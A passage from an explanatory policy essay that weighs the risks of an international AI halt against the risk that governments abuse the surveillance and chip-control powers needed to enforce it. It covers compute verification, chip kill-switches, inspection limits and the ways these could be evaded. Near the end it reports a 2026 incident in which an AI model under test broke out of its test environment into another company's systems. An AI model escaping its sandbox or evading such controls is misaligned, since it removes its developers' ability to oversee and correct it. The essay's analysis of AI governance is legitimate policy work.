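The programme has also grown lawfully. The US intelligence director's office, ODNI, disclosed that in 2025 the court approved a new category of collection to fight drug trafficking. In June 2026 the law itself lapsed because Congress did not act, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets collection run until that certification expires.

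British local councils have used surveillance powers for pettier purposes. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which newspapers often call an anti-terror law, regulates covert surveillance by many public bodies for many purposes. In 2008 Poole council used it to secretly watch a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that this was unlawful. Other councils used the Act against dog fouling and illegal dumping. According to official figures, public bodies outside law enforcement, including councils, authorised covert surveillance of this type 9,894 times in the year to March 2009 and 4,412 times in the year to March 2014. Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval, and they can generally use the power only for offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least six months.

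An emergency can start the same process. Singapore's government promised to use data from its Covid contact-tracing system only to trace infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations. After public anger, parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime.

In all three countries, officials found new uses for the power within a few years, and courts or legislators later partly reversed this expansion. None of these cases led to a dictatorship, but all three countries had working courts.

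Alexander contrasts medicine licensing, which mostly brought paperwork, with the American ban on cocaine, which brought police raids without warning, street searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports. A halt at stage 1 would resemble medicine licensing, because its rules would apply to a few large companies that want to stay in business. From stage 3 onwards it would be more like the cocaine ban, because officials would be searching for individuals who had good reason to hide.

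### When outsiders seize them

Even a careful and well-supervised government can lose control of a power it has built. In the summer of 2004, unknown intruders broke into the phone company Vodafone's Greek network and used its software for lawful police wiretaps, which the company had received in an upgrade but was not yet using. According to the computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, who later reconstructed the case, Vodafone's engineers could not see the taps because the company had not bought the companion program for managing them. Until March 2005, the intruders listened to about a hundred mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, several other ministers and the mayor of Athens. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence.

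In the United States, a 1994 law requires phone companies to build their networks so that the police can tap a line when a court allows it. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several of these companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, stole call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which could show a foreign government which of its spies the Americans were watching. The FBI said in 2025 that the wider campaign had hit at least 200 American companies and reached 80 countries.

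Salt Typhoon entered mainly through ordinary weaknesses in the networks, so the wiretap law did not cause the break-ins. But because of the law, the intruders found valuable information already gathered in one place. The Greek case is the clearer warning because the intruders listened in with the police's own tool.

Outsiders would have even stronger reasons to attack the controls behind a halt. A complete list of the world's AI chips would be useful to thieves and military planners. A switch for halting those chips would be much more valuable to an attacker, since anyone who could forge or block its messages might stop a large part of an economy. The switch could also fail without an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Chips that needed frequent permission to keep running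 would be vulnerable to a similar mistake, although engineers could reduce the risk by making each permission last for weeks.

### Inspections that stayed narrow

Nuclear inspectors have kept to their purpose for half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in about 190 states and carries out around 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the agency asked states for wider access, including to places where they had declared no nuclear material. The agency was still looking for nuclear weapons work, and it gained the wider access only in states that accepted the new rules.

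The Chemical Weapons Convention resembles controls on computing even more closely, because its inspectors enter factories that make ordinary products. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. In a normal year, its inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites. Companies may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they do not learn a company's recipes.

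These inspections stayed narrow for reasons besides good intentions. The inspectors mostly gather facts that are of little use for anything else, such as how enriched a batch of uranium is, whereas an archive of private messages can help with almost any investigation. The governments and companies under inspection also know when inspectors are present and have lawyers and diplomats who can object, while the campaign donors did not know that the FBI was searching for their names. Finally, the two agencies have no police or army, so they have to persuade governments to act on any violation they find.

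Counting chips in a registered building has much the same advantages, while reading people's conversations with AI has none. Plan A's halting switches would also give the governments that did the inspecting the power to punish.

One UN inspectorate was used for spying. In the 1990s a special commission searched Iraq for banned weapons with equipment and staff lent by governments. In early 1999 American newspapers revealed that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. That December the UN replaced the commission with one whose inspectors worked for the UN itself. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would inspect each other's data centres, and both governments would badly want to know what else was running there. Each would at least have the means to watch the other's inspectors closely. Iraq, defeated in war and under sanctions,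 largely lacked those means, and smaller countries under the treaty might be closer to Iraq's position.

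## Can the powers be limited by design or by law?

Engineers and legislators could limit many of these powers as long as dangerous AI still needs large data centres. Inspectors could check a data centre without reading its customers' messages, and governments could agree on a switch that can only stop all AI chips at once. As of 2026, the technical limits are still designs and early experiments, and most would fail if governments had to check billions of personal devices.

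### Checking a data centre without reading its data

The researcher Naci Cankaya describes the most detailed of these designs in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft. Cankaya assumes that two rival states want to check each other and that each would cheat or spy if it could do so unnoticed. The check has four steps.

1. Inspectors install network taps, which copy the data passing in and out of a group of servers. The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data and sees everything the tap sends out.
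2. The inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre. An operator who cannot produce data that gives the same hash fails the check.
3. At least three small sets of computers in the room repeat the recorded calculation. The operator trusts one set, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last. They check that the results match the record and that the rules allowed the work.
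4. If all three agree, they release a short verdict in a form that both states approved beforehand.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. If a share p of the work breaks the rules, n random checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one piece of work in a thousand is forbidden, 3,000 checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, however large the data centre is. In Cankaya's example, though, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, so 17 million could be forbidden at that rate. But a cheat who continued at that rate would face a new set of checks every day.

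The taps themselves cost little compared with a data centre. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) puts the initial cost of monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world at under 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the interview with Kokotajlo, give 0.1 to 1 percent for all of Plan A's verification hardware.

This design would make it much harder for inspectors to spy for their own government, as some did in Iraq in the 1990s. A Chinese inspector could confirm an American company's compliance without seeing its models or its customers' questions.

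Cankaya's scheme offers people little protection from their own government, because it treats each government and its companies as a single party and protects secrets only from the other party. The operator must store the data, or be able to recreate it, for as long as inspectors might ask for it. The local police could demand those records too, and keeping them would conflict with Plan A's promise of zero data retention.

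The rules could also expand. Cankaya wants the software in the sealed room to be easy to change, so that inspectors can enforce new rules and re-examine old records. The two governments could use the same flexibility to search for political criticism. Fixed software that looked only for training and unapproved models could be enough for a halt, and it would leave much less room for function creep.

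### What its researchers have not solved

Rival states can both inspect and fully trust only a few very basic electronic devices, a problem nuclear arms control researchers have worked on for three decades. Cankaya therefore relies on comparing the results of machines that different parties trust, and on guards, cameras and surprise inspections at every site. The sealed room needs the strictest protection because the inspectors' computers handle secret data there, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

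Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult, because AI chips round their results and the rounding depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together. Cankaya has done it for a small language model by recording these details. A critic of the draft objected that the requirement would slow down everyone's work, but later conceded that it was manageable for inference, though not for training. Cankaya agrees that inference should come first, with audits of finished models until inspectors can check training directly. That order suits a strict halt better than Plan A, because inspectors enforcing a halt could treat any work they could not reproduce as suspicious. Under Plan A, they would need to understand a great deal of permitted training.

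False alarms may be the hardest problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake by the AI system that screens the samples. If that system wrongly flagged one sample in 100,000 (an illustrative rate), a million checks a day would produce ten false alarms. Investigating them all would expose more and more secrets, while ignoring them would make cheating easier to hide. Cankaya leaves the procedure for investigations to later work.

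The taps also do nothing about data centres that inspectors have not found, including any built with the 1.5 percent of chips that Plan A expects to miss.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six methods: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. States could start using the last three fairly soon. They could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the parts have not yet been built or seriously tested against attack. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. That might be enough for a first version, but it seems short for equipment that has to withstand the intelligence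 services of two great powers.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a sealed room, because it lets an operator show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. The operator proves that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y, where the calculation C, the input x and the result y are all public. In a data centre, w would include the model and the customer's text, x would be the hashes from the tap, and y would be the verdict that the work followed the rules.

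Producing these proofs takes far more computation than the work they describe. In one experiment, a single data-centre GPU needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Inspectors need only samples, however, and Cankaya calculates that 100 such GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for the fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests had broken the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computation, though nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model.

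Another researcher tried to prove the chip's exact rounded arithmetic and found that a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation, even for tiny models. Standard proofs also reveal the model's general structure, which companies regard as a trade secret. Cankaya therefore keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice until they improve.

Privacy-preserving proofs of compliance would protect secrets better than any inspection, but they place no limit on the rules a government can enforce. A government could demand proof that none of a company's customers had asked about a banned book. The company could supply it without revealing any conversations, and the censorship would work just as well.

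### A switch that can only stop everything

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was more concerned with how governments would use a shutdown switch. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay about favouring defensive technologies, he suggested putting a security chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

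The same three signatures would unlock every machine, so the bodies could not keep one running without keeping them all running. Buterin would consider making the bodies publish the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter, so that they could not secretly give them to a favoured user. In an emergency, the bodies would withhold their signatures to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

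Under this scheme, nobody could use the switch to bankrupt one company or cut off an opposition party. Nobody could exempt an army either. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that ordinary regulation would exempt them. The scheme would also rule out the small, brief shutdowns that make Plan A's switches tempting.

Requiring all three bodies to sign would be dangerous, since any one of them could threaten to stop the world's AI by refusing. If each body also had a 0.1 percent chance of accidentally failing to sign in a given week (an illustrative figure), the chance of an unwanted shutdown within a year would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that to less than 0.02 percent, but two bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objections. Longer-lasting signatures would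 also reduce accidental shutdowns, but they would slow the response to an emergency.

An all-or-nothing switch is no use for routine enforcement, because stopping one illegal training run would also disable the chips of every hospital and business that relied on the same kind. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would preserve access to existing AI, so it would need other ways to punish violations.

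Other designs for chip licences allow the targeting that Buterin wants to prevent. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), each licence names one chip and sets how long that chip may work, which makes sense for stopping a smuggler. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which stops some essential operation unless it has recently received permission. The chip sends out random numbers from these blocks and receives licences in return, so whoever issues the licences could answer some chips and ignore others.

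Much of the protection in Buterin's proposal therefore depends on leaving the chip's identity out of the message. A government could add the identity in the next generation of chips, or sooner if it controlled updates to the security software. His essay does not include a detailed chip design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists problems that any such chip would face, including tampering by well-funded states, leaks of private data and the long wait before manufacturers could produce it in large numbers.

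### Expiry dates and narrow laws

An expiry date ends a power unless legislators vote to renew it. In 2001 the US Congress set one for sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the two that stayed temporary became the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which Congress ended when the provision came up for renewal in 2015. The deadline helped because Edward Snowden had revealed the programme two years earlier, so legislators knew what they were voting on.

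Expiry dates therefore work best against powers whose use the public can see. But if the law behind a halt lapsed, the taps and switches would still be in the data centres, and a later government could start using them again by passing a short new law. With a fixed end date, every government would also know when the race might resume and have a reason to prepare for it. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by making the basic ban permanent and requiring frequent renewal only for the most intrusive powers, such as searches and secret orders.

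A narrow statute could limit inspections to large clusters of AI chips and forbid officials to use the results for tax, policing or immigration. This would stop officials from gradually expanding their powers on their own, and would give courts a clear rule to enforce. At first the scope could be very small. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Baker and colleagues would check only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

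Those limits would be harder to maintain as AI methods improved, because the largest permitted cluster would have to keep shrinking. Legislators would have to widen the law repeatedly for reasons unrelated to abuse, which would make an abusive extension harder to recognise.

### Shared control, courts and publication

Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The draft treaty would require approval from both the United States and China. Shared control prevents either country from using the system against the other. It offers less protection to third countries, and neither government is likely to risk the agreement to defend the other's dissidents.

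According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country under Plan A would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. Having no global regulator lowers the risk of a worldwide tyranny but leaves each government in charge at home. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce settlements other than those raw power would dictate. An AI Futures Project member replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the present. That may be true, but a panel that had to rule before anyone flipped a switch would at least slow down an impulsive president.

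Courts can stop abuses that victims or auditors discover. The family that Poole council followed won its case because it had learned of the surveillance, but the donors whose names the FBI searched had no such chance. A law could require officials to notify people after an investigation and to publish every use of the switch, every refused licence and the number of searches. None of this would help much where judges answer to the ruling party, and a treaty with China could not make Chinese courts independent. The treaty could let foreign inspectors publish their findings, although both governments would probably insist on keeping some of them secret.

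### Spreading computing power

Plan A would also limit each government's leverage by spreading compute. Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that middle powers would receive a share of compute as a condition of joining, and that all companies would work under the same ceiling. If ten companies each had at least a quarter of the leader's compute, as the plan predicts for 2035, the leader would hold less than a third of their combined total. A customer refused by one company could turn to another, perhaps under a different government.

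But governments can block foreign services. Alexander points out that when the United States tells foreign companies to shut out American users, they comply. People with some technical skill might get around such blocks, but most people would not. And if the companies all used chips that Washington or Beijing could halt, they would still depend on those two governments, even if they were independent of one another. Spreading compute therefore protects better against a dominant company than against the states that run the agreement.

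### Acting early so that nobody has to watch home computers

Another strategy is to avoid needing the most intrusive powers. Governments would slow chip production and AI research while frontier training still needed a large data centre, so that home computers could not handle it for many decades. The supporter mentioned earlier puts the odds that curbing large industrial investment would be enough at about 85 percent. Governments could use the time to develop computers that protect privacy but cannot run dangerous code.

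A halt would be more effective if it started early. Suppose methods improve threefold a year before a halt and 1.5-fold a year during it. Each year of delay then allows as much progress as about 2.7 years of the halt would. Freezing consumer chips would also help. With methods improving 1.5-fold a year, a gaming card could repeat a frontier run after about 28 years if chips never improved, as calculated earlier, but after about 15 years if the speed available for a given price kept rising about 1.4-fold a year.

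The burden would fall on people who had done nothing dangerous. Phones and computers would improve more slowly, as would medicine and science that relied on better chips. Governments would also have to restrict AI research years before anyone could show that an idea was harmful. That would put thousands of researchers under supervision to spare billions of people from it. If the halt later collapsed, the remaining time would depend on how much progress had continued in secret or in neighbouring fields.

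Nuclear research suggests that the restrictions might take effect too late in the research process. A physicist who disagreed with the supporter pointed out that scientists freely publish basic work on lasers that could one day make uranium enrichment much cheaper. The authorities would probably step in only when someone tried to build an enrichment system. The supporter was content with a similar rule for AI. General computer science would stay free, but officials would visit anyone who published a paper that doubled training efficiency. That rule would discourage investors and ambitious companies, but it might not catch an entirely new approach until its last stages.

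Buterin doubts that slowing technology can work indefinitely. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has succeeded so far, but argues that in any world short of totalitarianism, whoever cheats most successfully will eventually get ahead. He also regards his own switch as temporary, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. He would use the delay to strengthen defences against hacking, disease and manipulation.

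### Billions of personal devices

Nearly all of these limits depend on having few places to check. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The table shows what would happen if dangerous training could also run on an ordinary personal computer.

| Limit | Would it still work? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and sealed rooms | No | Every home would need guarded equipment |
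| Zero-knowledge proofs | Mostly not | A proof about declared work cannot show that the computer did nothing else |
| All-or-nothing switch | Only in an emergency | It would stop all personal computing, and older devices would lack it |
| Expiry dates and publication | Yes | They apply to the law, however many devices it covers |
| Narrow scope | No | The law would have to cover almost everyone |
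| Shared control between rivals | Unlikely | Few people would let a foreign state help control their computers |
| Early limits on chips and research | Only beforehand | They cannot recall devices or methods that people already have |

Random sampling works in a data centre because a large training run takes up a noticeable share of the activity there. But if a dangerous project ran on just one of the world's roughly 6.5 billion personal computers and phones, inspectors who checked 3,000 devices at random would have about a one in two million chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to check about 6.2 billion devices, which is close to universal surveillance.

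A test that wrongly flagged one device in a million each day would also send investigators after 6,500 innocent people daily. Courts could not examine that many cases carefully, and requiring specific evidence before each search would leave most hidden projects unsearched.

States may resist far smaller intrusions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Governments own those devices and could at least negotiate over them, but no treaty could obtain the consent of every phone owner.

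A consumer chip that could not train AI would make monitoring unnecessary, but nobody has shown how to make one that still does everything else people want. As a compromise, the supporter of early action proposes that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 run only approved software, while ordinary processors stay unrestricted. Most people would hardly notice, but researchers and small companies would need permission to run their programs. The compromise would also fail once ordinary processors became good enough to train AI.

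## Is the power more dangerous than the AI it would stop?

If superintelligence is near and hard to control, governing large data centres is probably the smaller danger, even if governments behave badly. The two dangers are much closer in size if the regime governs every computer in every country, because a tyranny with that reach might never end. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon see little reason to accept either regime.

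### A break-even formula

Let a be the fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction, that a regime would bring about, and let b be the rise in the chance of a lasting tyranny. Let w be how bad that tyranny is relative to the catastrophe, so that w = 2 means twice as bad. If the two chances are p and q without the regime, the expected harm is p + wq without it and (p − a) + w(q + b) with it. On these two risks alone, the regime is worth having if

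a > w × b

The starting levels p and q cancel out, so only the changes matter.

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. If a regime cut that to 3 percent (a figure chosen for illustration), the reduction, *a*, would be 7 percentage points. The table shows the largest rise in the chance of tyranny worth accepting for this and two other values of *a*.

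| How bad tyranny is (w) | a = 1 point | a = 7 points | a = 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as the catastrophe (0.5) | 2 points | 14 points | 70 points |
| Equally bad (1) | 1 point | 7 points | 35 points |
| Twice as bad (2) | 0.5 points | 3.5 points | 17.5 points |

Moving w from 0.5 to 2 changes the answer fourfold, but estimates of a differ far more. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if governments make a strong agreement to slow down and 75 percent if almost nobody makes an effort. An agreement alone would not account for the whole 68-point gap, because AI companies also take much more care in his best case. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away might put a below 1 point. The value of b depends more on the regime than on who is estimating it, since an inspector in a data centre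 and a world police force offer a tyrant very different opportunities.

### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan explains how a tyranny could become permanent in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He begins with why the worst governments of the twentieth century ended. Hitler fell because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, secure in power even while millions of their people starved, and their successors relaxed the system.

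Caplan thinks they did so mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian government could prevent this by cutting off foreign contact, but then it would stop learning from other countries, fall behind them, and eventually become weak enough for those countries to remove it.

A world state would have no rivals, so its officials would have no better government to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without another state overtaking it.

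Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make such a regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and hidden sceptics inside the ruling party were the real danger to it. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out such sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. If he is right, merging the world's governments would do more to make a tyranny permanent than reading everyone's files.

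Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance at 3 percent if parents remain free to use the technology as they wish, and 10 percent if governments regulate it extensively. He admits that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork.

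They still help distinguish the regimes. If a halt required a single world government, b would be about 20 points, the difference between 25 and 5 percent. The halt would then have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 points if w is 1, or 40 if w is 2. If a coalition controlling AI chips raised the chance of an eventual world government by only 10 points, b would be about 2.5 points, and a regime with a = 7 would be worth having even if w were 2.

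A coalition might grow, however. Caplan describes how environmental treaties could lead to world government: countries sign one broad treaty, put economic pressure on those that refuse, and create a global agency that ends up running much of their domestic policy. The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would deliberately take the first two steps.

*Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, by contrast, finds very little evidence that dictatorships last. It points out that most Latin American dictatorships gave way to democracies, and that Britain's rulers extended the vote without being overthrown. But it allows that a world government might face no pressure to match a better neighbour, and Caplan's argument depends on that condition.

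Caplan also suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", which would put w above 1. Yet he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, though he did not believe that it was. In a post for Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost sleep over his own scenario. So he warned about governments while holding a very low estimate of a, which he made long before AI could do most of what it does now.

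### Chip controls while democracy is weakening

The specialist who looked for a way to block only the dangerous uses of AI chips worries about a much nearer future. Some proposals would give a government or coalition control over the world's supply of computing power. The specialist argues that people would call such control draconian in any other context, and that whoever held it would gain great power because the controls are so strict and the chips so important.

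The specialist thinks creating such a power now would be especially risky because democracy is declining quickly and leaders are more likely to be able to use that power to entrench themselves. The result could include so much suffering and loss of liberty that it would be worse than having no future at all. The specialist's personal judgment is that the controls would probably add significantly more risk than they removed. The specialist argues more firmly that supporters of a halt have a duty to weigh the two risks.

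Weak institutions raise b, which can be calculated by multiplying three probabilities: the chance that somebody willing to abuse the controls comes to power, the chance that courts and voters fail to stop them, and the chance that the result lasts. With invented values of 20, 25 and 40 percent, b is 2 points. If democratic decline raised the first two to 40 and 60 percent, b would be nearly 10 points. A regime with a = 7 and w = 1 would be worth having in the first case but not in the second, even though its rules would be identical.

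The same leader would also be dangerous without a halt, because he could take over the leading AI company. Chip controls would therefore have to help him more than a race would for the specialist's argument to show that b may be large.

### Would a race be worse for freedom?

Scher and colleagues think a race would be worse. They accept that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, since it would concentrate AI infrastructure in fewer places, monitor training and track researchers. But if companies keep racing and one builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect control to rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". On that view, a halt would lower the chance of lasting tyranny, making b negative, and any fall in the chance of catastrophe would be a further benefit.

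In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo similarly argues that a president cannot easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, because threatening to bomb his own cities would achieve little. Superintelligence, he says, would be useful in domestic power struggles too, and he sees "a very real chance" that the United States would stop being a democracy.

Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country subjugate the others. Caplan replied in his chapter that modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its monopoly long enough to do so. That answer is reasonable if AI improves gradually, but much weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

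MIRI's reply is awkward, though, because an AI can make someone a tyrant only if it obeys them. The more likely AI is to escape human control, the less likely this kind of tyranny becomes. Suppose those who control an obedient superintelligence have a 20 percent chance of creating a lasting tyranny, and a halt carries a 5 percent chance of one.

| Chance that superintelligence escapes control | Chance of tyranny without a halt | b |
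|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 18 percent | −13 points |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | −5 points |
| 95 percent | 1 percent | +4 points |

The reply is therefore most useful for persuading people who are less worried about losing control than MIRI is. Yudkowsky and Soares's views are close to the bottom row, where b is positive but matters little compared with a fall of up to 95 points in the chance of catastrophe. The table also assumes a permanent halt. A ten-year delay would mostly postpone the danger from people who control superintelligence, unless governments used the time to build better checks on them.

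Yudkowsky and Soares offer a simpler defence in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add little to their power. The ban would also apply to governments, so officials could not keep superintelligence for themselves. They say that a ban made today need not intrude on the average person any more than controls on nuclear weapons do. But they concede that if chips and methods keep improving, meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years, so their low estimate of b depends on acting soon and on stopping the research behind those improvements.

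### The costs that Scott Alexander accepts

Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines is also a claim that b is small. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he points out that the American government tracks the anti-anxiety drug Xanax from factory to patient, yet a month's supply costs about $14 and people who don't take it hardly notice the tracking. He admits that the system causes plenty of irritation and occasional severe shortages. He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

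He lists three costs to freedom under Plan A and calls them substantial:

- The chip industry would go from about average to among the most heavily regulated 5 percent of American industries. His own guess was milder, while a chip expert he consulted expected an even larger change, from the 20th percentile to the 95th.
- Governments might tax consumer hardware for a while to hold demand at about the level of 2034, until manufacturers had designed chips that could not train AI.
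- Companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

Alexander thinks governments may ban open-weight models anyway, for fear of hackers, even if companies can still afford to give them away. If so, the loss of these models should not count fully toward b, which measures only what the regime adds. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* agrees that open models have a fairly low chance of surviving but sees no reason to give up on them. Companies can run such models on their own servers, out of a government's sight. The piece compares open models to strong encryption, which protects even people who rarely use it, because they can switch to it if they need to and those who do use it don't stand out as suspects.

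The list leaves out two of the features that worry critics most. Plan A would let a foreign government halt a country's chips, and its equipment would make most uses of AI readable. Both could do far more harm than extra paperwork if the wrong people controlled them. Alexander's comparison holds for registering and inspecting factories, but pharmacy regulators have no comparable power to shut down services in other countries.

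### Comparing different regimes

Caplan was writing about a world government, and some of the harshest language about Plan A describes control over everybody's computer. Alexander and MIRI defend rules for chip factories and data centres, and MIRI also defends limits on research. These people could agree on every value in the formula and still reach opposite conclusions because they are evaluating different things. Hardly any of them wants the strictest controls. Scher and colleagues reject monitoring home computers, and the chip specialist accepts some export controls.

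Some of the disagreement remains after this correction. The specialist objects to strict control of AI chips even if laptops are left alone, and the critic of Plan A objects to taps inside data centres.

The rest is mostly about whether the lighter regime would turn into the heavier one. Suppose, for illustration, that controls on data centres raise the chance of lasting tyranny by 1 point and controls on all computers raise it by 20. If the first has a 10 percent chance of leading to the second, b is about 3 points; at 50 percent, it is more than 10. That chance depends largely on whether better methods make small computers dangerous before the halt ends.

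A lighter regime might also reduce the danger from AI less. Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people who use AI to help solve the control problem to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks a full shutdown, with its extra powers, has a better chance, and he values Plan A partly because it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to adopt a shutdown.

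### What each side says about the other's estimate

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who has examined Plan A's restrictions in some detail, calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he accepts that it is meant to avoid that. He says it violates at least the spirit of American protections for speech and against searches. He also considers runaway AI a made-up threat, and a smaller one than China's current oppression of millions of people. He would change his mind given evidence that AI could improve very quickly, escape control and plausibly turn against people.

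The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which companies race ahead and nothing goes seriously wrong, when a fair comparison would include the catastrophes the plan might prevent. He has also noticed that people who equate chip controls with dystopia usually doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, and he agrees that anyone who doubts this should oppose Plan A.

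Naam's conditions are reasonable, and an incident in 2026 partly met one of them. An AI that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident showed that developers can lose control of a system for a while, but not that AI can improve itself explosively, which Naam thinks is improbable because of diminishing returns.

Vitalik Buterin thinks the whole argument depends on how capable AI will become. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and he would be closer to the supporters of Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. He says of the plan that "it's naive, but every other option is naive squared". He is unsure which forecast is right. Suppose the plan would cut the chance of catastrophe by 35 percentage points if superintelligence is near and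 by nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that superintelligence is near should expect the plan to cut the risk by about 32 points, while someone who puts that chance at 5 percent should expect a cut of less than 2. These two people could disagree about the plan even if they had the same fears about government.

Buterin suggests that both sides should agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, because developers have already passed several supposed red lines without much debate.

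### Defences as an alternative

Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance has drawn similar objections. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accuses him of offering a one-size-fits-all cure and warns of the enormous risks of totalitarianism. A reader defended Bostrom, pointing out that he discusses those risks himself.

People who share the objection often want to make society harder to attack. Buterin's list includes secure hardware, software that programmers can mathematically prove correct, protection against pandemics and reliable food supplies. These measures are worth having whether or not superintelligence is near, and most would give governments little extra power over their citizens.

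In the formula, these defences have a positive a and a b close to zero. They can also weaken the case for a halt. Suppose a halt alone would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 3 percent. If defences have already cut it to 6 percent, the halt would lower it by only 3 more points, and people should accept less risk of tyranny in return.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be easier to use than to stop. Defenders might eventually win in other areas, for example by securing all critical software, but attackers could have better AI during the years before that work is finished. Superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody has prepared for. These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, but work on them should still continue during a halt.

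### The benefits that a halt would give up

A halt would also delay or prevent whatever good more capable AI could do. If c is that loss, measured on the same scale as the catastrophe, the condition becomes

a > w × b + c

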